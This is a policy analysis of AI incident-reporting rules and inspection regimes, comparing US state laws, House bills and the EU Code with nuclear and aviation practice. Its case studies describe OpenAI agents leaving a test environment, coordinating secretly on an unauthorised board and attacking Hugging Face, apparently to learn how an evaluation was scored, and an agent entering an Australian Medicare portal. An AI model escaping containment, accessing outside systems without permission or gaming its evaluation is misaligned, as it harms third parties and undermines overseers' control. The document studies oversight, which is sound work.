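A licensing body cannot watch a developer all the time, so most of what it knows will come from the developer itself. Some will arrive in scheduled reports, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The rest will be notices of particular events, which the developer must send within hours or days.

Three American states have passed laws that require both routine reports and incident notices, with much of the wording in common. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE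 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act's Code of Practice sets reporting duties for its signatories.

### Registration and notice of training runs

The RAISE Act comes closest to a licence. Its amended text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's trading names, its addresses and three people the office can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

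Illinois will require a similar statement, and the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license outside evaluators, would require one every year at federal level. Nothing in New York's text lets the office refuse a complete statement, so filing registers a company without the office deciding whether it is fit to do the work. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois, and would be $10,000 a day under the FRONTIER Act. A full year at the state rate would come to $365,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

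The ownership list in the New York form is worth copying into a licence, because a licensing body has to know when a company it licenses changes hands. The form would show the change only after it happened, whereas a nuclear operator needs consent before changing hands.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to give notice before a training run. SB 53 covers a company once it starts a run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but the company's first report on the model isn't due until release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned and ongoing frontier training, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act still requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will. Companies budget for large runs well in advance, so this duty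 can arise before training starts, but the Commission can't use the notice to stop the run.

A licence that required notice of training would also have to define a training run. All three states count the computing used for the original training together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations in the original training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 crosses the American threshold partway through reinforcement learning, when it is too late to give notice "before training". The notice would therefore have to cover all the computing planned for the model, and the company would have to send a new one whenever it planned to use more.

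### Reports on released and unreleased models

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. New York and Illinois require much the same.

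California lets the developer black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if it keeps the original for five years, but does not require it to send the original to the state. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give an unredacted copy to the new Under Secretary of Commerce. A licensing body would also need unredacted copies, because the passages a company removes for security reasons are often the ones that describe the danger.

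The European reports are fuller, and companies need not publish them. A signatory to the Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report first.

Reports tied to release don't cover models that a company keeps to itself, and the problems described below arose in such models. The American laws address this by requiring a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company chooses the alternative schedule, whereas in New York the office has to agree to it. The phrase "any assessment" leaves a gap, since a company that made no assessment in a quarter would have nothing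 to summarise. However, its published safety framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide by a research group that tests frontier models, points out that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. A company could close the gap by choosing to promise quarterly assessments in its framework.

The states keep the summaries confidential, and the public will see only yearly reports that combine and anonymise information about incidents. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These reports may contain little detail, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the company from a report detailed enough to be useful.

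### Who signs

Neither California nor New York makes an executive sign the company's reports. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are made reasonably and in good faith. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead requires the lead auditor to sign, certifying the results of the yearly audit. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require the outside evaluator to sign.

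Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report personally, and a wilfully false certificate can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Rep. Jayapal's charter scheme would require quarterly certificates from AI companies.

The most useful certification from an AI executive would be that the company has reported every incident it knows of. The executive would have to ask the safety and security teams before signing. Without the certificate, a company that hides an incident has only failed to file a report, and can claim that nobody recognised the event as reportable. A false certificate would be a far clearer ground for revocation than a missing report.

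### How reactor owners give notice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's system has been tested for longer. Section 50.72 of its rules, in the long-standing text, sets three deadlines for telephoning the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed day and night.

- **One hour:** the owner has declared an emergency, or has departed from the licence to protect the public.
- **Four hours:** the plant has begun a shutdown that its technical specifications require, an automatic system has shut down a running reactor unexpectedly, or the owner plans a news release or a call to another agency about a matter of public safety.
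- **Eight hours:** a main safety barrier has seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a system from doing its safety job.

After the call, the owner must keep the NRC informed if the situation gets worse and keep the line open if the NRC asks. Section 50.73 requires a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. The report must give the sequence of events, the cause, the safety consequences, the steps taken to prevent a repeat and any earlier events of the same kind. The NRC publishes both the calls and the written reports.

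The deadlines can be so short because the call is separate from the report. The owner does not need to understand an event to telephone about it, and can retract the notice if the event turns out to be trivial, as owners regularly do. The rules also spare operators most of the judgement about severity by listing events they can recognise on the spot. For example, a control room supervisor can tell whether the reactor has tripped without estimating how many people might have died.

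An AI licence could easily copy the rule that a planned news release triggers a report to the regulator. The rule rests on the assumption that anything worth telling the press is worth telling the regulator first, and it applies however the licence defines harm.

### The AI deadlines

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Clock starts when the developer | Ordinary deadline | Other deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
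| SB 53 (California) | In force | Discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts 1 January 2027 | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | 24 hours, same test |
| Illinois act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Learns enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours, same test |
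| EU Code of Practice | Applies to signatories | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Learns enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours, to the police, same test |
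| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | Knows or reasonably believes that it occurred | 7 days | Shorter if the risk is imminent or ongoing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Becomes aware of the incident | 15 days | None |

The deadlines have been getting shorter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that an earlier bill allowed 15 days. California's 15-day deadline will matter less once New York's law is in force, because a developer that operates in both states will have to report to New York first. All three states let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, though New York would still require copies of the reports. An international licence could likewise accept compliance with equivalent rules, so that a company does not have to write several reports about the same incident.

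Most of the rules still give a developer days to report an incident, while a reactor owner has hours. The EU Code also oddly allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack. But it is the only one of these rules with a reporting timetable that runs from the first notice until after the incident is resolved. Under the Code, a company sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

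### What counts as an incident

The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

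In these laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable until somebody is hurt, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. California's protections for AI whistleblowers use a slightly wider definition that also counts weight theft that damages property, according to the copy on FindLaw. That definition helps decide which employees are protected but doesn't change what the company must report.

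The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control reportable, even if no injury results. The bill has been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It does not define loss of control, and developers would probably read the phrase more narrowly than regulators.

Two other House bills are more specific. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June (GovInfo, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). It lists behaviours such as evading human oversight, resisting shutdown and trying to gain unauthorised access to systems, and also covers attempted thefts of weights that had a credible prospect of success. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, defines a "loss-of-control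 scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). DW described an agent that left its test environment, reached the internet and broke in to fulfil its task. After its own investigation, METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was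 scored.

The next table applies each rule as though it had been in force, and counts from 20 July.

| Rule | Reportable? | Exemption for testing | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | Only for tests designed to elicit the deception | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | Same | 23 July |
| Illinois act | Probably not | Same | 23 July |
| EU Code | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach | None | 25 July |
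| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as loss of control | None for loss of control | 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Narrow, and unlikely to apply | 27 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Any structured testing | 4 August |

SB 53 was the only American law here that applied. The attack killed and injured nobody, and no reported loss came near $1 billion, so it could be reportable only as deception. The testing exemption covers tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. It would not have excused OpenAI, because this evaluation was designed to bring out hacking. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Their secret messages on an unauthorised board suggest that they did, but breaking out of an enclosure is not in itself deceptive. The law would also require evidence that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might have advised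 reporting, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting.

Europe's rule was clearer because the Code, which OpenAI has signed, expressly includes cyberattacks in its five-day reporting tier. However, under the AI Act's original timetable, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a week after the report was due.

On a plain reading, the attack by OpenAI's agents would not have been a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI confirmed the attack, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents it as a response. But the draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled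 environment, so OpenAI could not have relied on that term once its agents had reached the internet, but "other structured testing" has no such limit. The government's emergency power to order a shutdown also depends on a covered incident, so on this reading it would not have applied either.

The AI Incident Reporting Act handles testing better. It exempts behaviour only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do once deployed. If a model being tested on hacking inside an enclosure attacked an outside company, the exemption would not apply, because the evaluation was not designed to elicit that attack. A licence condition could use a simpler rule that ends any exemption when an effect reaches a system outside the test.

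The starting date of 20 July is open to argument, because OpenAI's systems held the agents' messages from the first day and the attack was public by 16 July. Under the New York, Illinois and FRONTIER rules, the reporting period begins when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company has probably not learned what is in logs it has not read, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report.

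### The Medicare portal

This weakness matters more in the other case. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August, at least 44 days later, and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

OpenAI learned of the incident in August and reported it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later depending on the date it found out. The report would have been late under any deadline of seven days or less. Under a 15-day deadline, it would have been on time only if OpenAI found out on 26 August or later.

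The incident may not have been reportable under all of these rules. Under the shared state definition, a visit to a government portal that injures nobody is reportable only if the agent deceived its developer. The FRONTIER Act would cover it if the agent went there against OpenAI's instructions or outside them, since that is a loss of control in any ordinary sense of the term. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an attempt to access a system without authorisation. The EU Code would require a report only if the access amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act does not limit the reporting duty to incidents inside the EU.

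The AI Kill Switch Act's testing exemption would apply if the agent was taking part in a structured test on 18 June. It would not apply if the agent was working for a user, and probably not if it strayed during training, because training a model is not the same as testing it. Only the company would know what the agent was doing, which is a reason to give the licensing body the logs as well as the report.

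It would be better to start the notice period when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. The licence could require the company to review records of its agents' outside connections within a fixed time, perhaps a week, and treat the company as knowing whatever the records show from then on. Under this rule, the Medicare notice would have been due by the end of June. Reviewing the records of many thousands of agents is a large job, but a company needs to know what its agents have connected to for safety reasons anyway, and other AI models could do much of the work.

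### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling, but they realised their mistake in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Nobody had passed on the lesson from Davis-Besse to the operators there, who made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. The NRC's eight-hour category, for faults that could have stopped a safety system from working, is meant to catch events like the one at Davis-Besse.

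Apart from a clause on deceptive models, the state AI laws do not cover near misses, because they define an incident by death, injury or enormous damage. One clause of the AI Incident Reporting Act covers events that were reasonably likely to cause serious harm but did not, because of luck or somebody else's action rather than the developer's own safeguards. Under that clause alone, a developer whose last safeguard held after all the others had failed would not have to report. The NRC would want a report about a reactor in that position, and an AI regulator should want one about an AI system.

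Voluntary schemes would cover a wider range of events. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national reporting hub that would collect reports of both confirmed harms and "hazards", meaning situations likely to cause harm. The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws and failures.

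A wide definition of what must be reported can produce too many reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers capabilities as well as incidents, including evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially speed up AI research where that could have serious implications for security. Frontier developers already use their models to write much of their code, so they could end up reporting every new model under this heading, and officials would stop reading closely. The NRC avoids this by letting plants record minor faults in their own logs of problems and corrections, which NRC inspectors can read at any time. An AI licence could likewise require immediate notice of any effect outside the company's systems, any unauthorised copying of weights and any successful evasion of monitoring, and leave the rest in a log open to inspectors.

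### Candour and punishment

A company that expects to lose its licence over a report has a reason not to file it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would therefore grant broad immunity. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, in court or in an administrative proceeding, and no level of government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still act on a report to prevent harm. They could also punish a failure to report and pursue the underlying conduct with independently obtained evidence.

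A rule against using a developer's incident report as evidence against it would suit a scheme whose only purpose is to learn, but it fits badly with a licence. If a developer reported that thieves had copied its model weights from an unguarded server, the licensing body would have to prove the breach from other evidence. Inspectors on site might make that possible. If the body could not prove the breach, a prompt report would protect the company from the consequences of what it reported.

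The AI Kill Switch Act offers much less protection to developers that report, since voluntary disclosure of a violation is only one of several factors in setting the fine. The state laws keep incident reports out of public records, which spares developers embarrassment but not legal risk. The NRC's practice is in between. Reports to the NRC are public and it can act on them, but its enforcement policy reduces or waives the fine when the owner found and fixed the problem.

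American aviation instead protects people who report incidents by having them report to an agency that cannot discipline them. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have sent accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can discipline them, may not use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA first tried running the scheme itself, but pilots did not trust it.

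An AI developer needs more protection from punishment for reporting an event when outsiders are unlikely to discover it. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack and told the public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. If a model deceives its monitors and never touches an outside system, only the company's staff will know, and a regulator that relies on punishment will seldom hear of it. A licence could therefore have developers report incidents with outside effects to the licensing body, without immunity, and near misses inside the company to a separate office that cannot revoke licences, as in aviation. That office would send anonymised lessons to every licence holder.

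Anonymity is harder to preserve among a handful of developers than among hundreds of thousands of pilots. The lessons are also commercially sensitive, since an account of how a model evaded its monitoring reveals how the monitoring works. Employees are some check on a company that stays silent, and California lets those responsible for managing critical safety risks sue if their employer retaliates against them for speaking out. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, gives learning from failures as the reason for requiring incident reports and preserved records. That is a reason to share lessons, but none of the bills would require the government to tell one developer what another has learned.

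### Telling other states

In the Medicare case, the company was American and the affected government was Australian. Neither the state laws nor the House bills described here would have required an American official to tell Australia. California and Illinois may pass reports to the federal government and to their own agencies, and New York may pass them to "other governmental entities" as it sees fit. Reports under the EU Code go to European authorities.

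In 1986 states agreed on when and how to notify each other of nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. By September governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force that October. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the states that are or may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. That state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Each party names an authority that other states can contact, and the IAEA keeps the list.

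The convention puts the duty to notify on the state, because the state can compel the operator to report and can be held to a treaty. The same arrangement would suit an AI agreement. The developer would notify its national licensing body, which would notify the affected state and a treaty secretariat. A notice could be required after an agent's unauthorised entry into a system in another country, or after the theft of a frontier model's weights, which would affect every party.

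Such a treaty would be harder to uphold for AI incidents than for reactor accidents. Neighbours can measure fallout, as Sweden did, but a government whose portal an AI agent has entered may never find out unless somebody tells it. The state that receives the developer's report may also have reasons to keep it quiet. The report could describe a flaw in foreign software that the state's intelligence services would like to use, or reveal that a national champion's security has failed. The 1986 convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify.

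A licence could partly remedy this by requiring the developer itself to tell the owner of any system its agents had entered without permission, at the same time as it told its own regulator. The developer could also have to send the secretariat the date and country of the event. Australia would then not depend on Washington's goodwill, and the secretariat could ask any government why it had not passed on a notice.

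## Inspectors inside the company

A regulator that relies on reports learns only what the developer noticed and chose to pass on. An inspector can compare the reports with the logs and ask staff about things that nobody wrote down. Nuclear regulation has two kinds of inspector. The NRC's resident inspectors spend years at one American plant and judge whether its owner runs it safely. The IAEA's safeguards inspectors check whether governments have told the truth about their nuclear material.

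### The resident inspector

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting inspectors permanently to reactors in the late 1970s and keeps at least two at each site. Section 50.70 of its rules requires the owner to give them a rent-free office for their exclusive use, where nobody can watch or overhear them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The suggested size is 250 square feet, according to FindLaw, and the NRC supplies the furniture and telephones.

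The owner must also grant "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once inspectors have identified themselves and met the plant's security and radiation rules. The NRC added the comparison with employees after people who commented on its draft suggested it. AI companies now use almost the same phrase. Another paragraph forbids staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived.

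A resident inspector can therefore walk into the control room at any hour, read the maintenance records and sit in on meetings. But two people cannot watch several hundred workers, so they check only a sample of the work. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors were on site. They knew of some symptoms, such as rust clogging the air filters, but did not trace them to the lid.

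### The safeguards inspector

States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and IAEA inspectors check these accounts by counting, weighing and sampling it. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. The inspectors aim to notice in time if a state diverts enough material for a bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

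Under the basic agreements, routine inspectors may visit only agreed points in declared facilities. Iraq took advantage of this to hide an enrichment programme, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of it was at a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which each state decides whether to accept. It requires wider declarations and gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the agreed points, normally at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already on a site for an inspection can ask to see any other place there at two hours' notice. On complementary access visits, inspectors may look around, take dust samples and use radiation detectors.

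The protocol gives IAEA inspectors no right to search the country at will or to question individual scientists. The state may send officials to accompany them and may refuse particular inspectors. In 2023 Iran used this right to exclude about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in the country. The IAEA pays its inspectors from member states' contributions, and its board can report a breach to the UN Security Council.

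Two hours' notice is too short for a uranium plant to remove the evidence, because traces of uranium stay in a room for years, but it is long enough for an AI company to delete files. Under either inspection model, an AI inspector would therefore need logs that the company cannot alter, stored from the day the licence begins.

### What an AI inspector would need to see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a research group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An inspector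 would therefore need at least:

- unreleased models, including versions saved partway through training, and enough compute to test them;
- training logs, which show what the company rewarded and whether the model earned rewards by cheating;
- compute records, which show how much each training run used and what else the chips were doing;
- records of internal use, including what the company's models may do unsupervised and what its monitors flagged;
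- private interviews with staff.

The compute records would let an inspector do something like nuclear accounting. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, each rated at 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^26 in 90 days. If the company declares one training run of 5 × 10^25 operations in that time, it has about 2.6 × 10^26 left to explain. Serving customers and running experiments might account for all of them, and the inspector could check the records of both. This check needs no access to the model, but it covers only data centres that the inspector knows about.

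Staff interviews matter most where records are poor. In October METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That access would let an evaluator repeat an experiment, but if the company ignored the result, only the people who made that decision can explain why.

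### Managed access

An inspector who sees all this could carry away trade secrets, or techniques that a hostile state would want. Managed access, a practice used in arms control, partly addresses this risk. Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for arrangements that protect sensitive information, as long as they don't prevent the IAEA from ruling out undeclared nuclear work. The state might cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the inspectors' route.

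Nuclear inspectors can monitor a uranium enrichment plant without learning the design of its centrifuges, which is secret partly because it would help others build a bomb. They use detectors outside the pipes and dust samples to check that nobody is enriching the uranium beyond the declared level. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure plutonium from a warhead inside a closed container and display only a green or red light.

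An AI developer could run an inspector's test on its own machines and let the inspector leave with only the score. Inspectors could read training code in a room without phones. The company could also calculate a fingerprint of the model weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later use it to confirm that the released model is the one they tested, without ever holding a copy.

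These methods work when the inspector can separate the fact from the company's secrets. A run's total compute is easy to separate from the training method, but the reason a model learned to deceive its monitors is hard to separate, because it probably lies in the training method itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and on interviews with employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's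 work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

This arrangement differed from managed access because METR saw the secrets and agreed not to publish them. Outsiders have to trust METR's conclusion, but a licensing body would not have to if the licence entitled it to the full report.

An evaluator that holds secrets also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. If a licence required SL3 of developers but set no security requirement for their inspectors, thieves would target the inspectors first.

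### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with standing access to a developer's staff, systems and unreleased models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company on 12 September to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since offered very different terms.

Negotiations were difficult at first. Reuters reported in October that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Then, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally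 privileged information or model architecture (the network's internal design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and will not need permission to publish.

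Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The arrangement is weaker than that comparison suggests. A bank examiner works for the regulator, can see whatever the law allows, not only what the bank agrees to show, and reports to officials who can punish the bank. METR publishes its findings, whereas examiners tell the public almost nothing, but for a licence, reporting to officials matters more than publishing.

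OpenAI began by publishing its own requirements, which included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitors.

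Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

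The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these terms, because the loss of control in July involved internal models. The board committee will see those results, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the committee does with them.

Apollo's team may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company if anyone else approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

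According to Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company from gossip, and an honest company could accept it. But an employee with something serious to report would find the NRC's private office far more useful.

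Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also doubts that Goodfire is an assessor in the ordinary sense. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks to him like a contract for services.

### Evaluators with legal powers

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years to retain a licensed verification organisation as an outside evaluator. The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. If the evaluator determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order.

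The 72-hour duty is narrow. The bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is about as high as the state laws', and a risk counts as imminent only if it is present or impending. An evaluator who had watched OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face could reasonably have concluded that the attack did not meet that test. The duty also begins only when the evaluator reaches a conclusion, so an evaluator can delay it by asking for more data. A licence could instead require evaluators to pass on any event that the developer must report, as soon as they learn of it.

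According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before developers used them internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use would address Apollo's complaint about late testing better than any check at release. Using government evaluators would also avoid the awkwardness of a private firm reporting its own client.

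Article 91 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents and further information from a provider. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including to its source code. Article 93 lets it ask for corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market.

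These articles do not let the AI Office enter a company's premises or station anyone there. The Commission can, however, enter premises under competition law, and its officials arrive unannounced at companies they suspect of running a cartel. An AI Office evaluator in Brussels can study a model closely but will not hear staff mention that a team has stopped reading its alerts.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | What they see | Whom they must tell |
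|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides access | Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not architecture or customer data | No public authority; METR publishes, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers compute | OpenAI, which approves each person | Selected models, tests and transcripts | OpenAI's board committee; the public, on released models only |
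| Verification organisation (FRONTIER Act, July version) | The developer, as client | The developer, from organisations that the government licenses | Unredacted records at any time | Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours, if risk is imminent |
| Government evaluators (SAFE AI Act draft) | The government, as employer | The government | Models before internal use and before release | Their own department |
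| EU AI Office | The EU | The AI Office, or the Commission for outside experts | Documents; the model and its source code on request | The Commission, of which the office is part |

### Capture

Regulators call an inspector "captured" when the inspector comes to serve the interests of the company under inspection. The usual explanation is money. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

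Anthropic's use of Accenture raises the same concern. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it. Accenture may meet this rule, since it is far too large to depend on one client. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture would not meet that standard.

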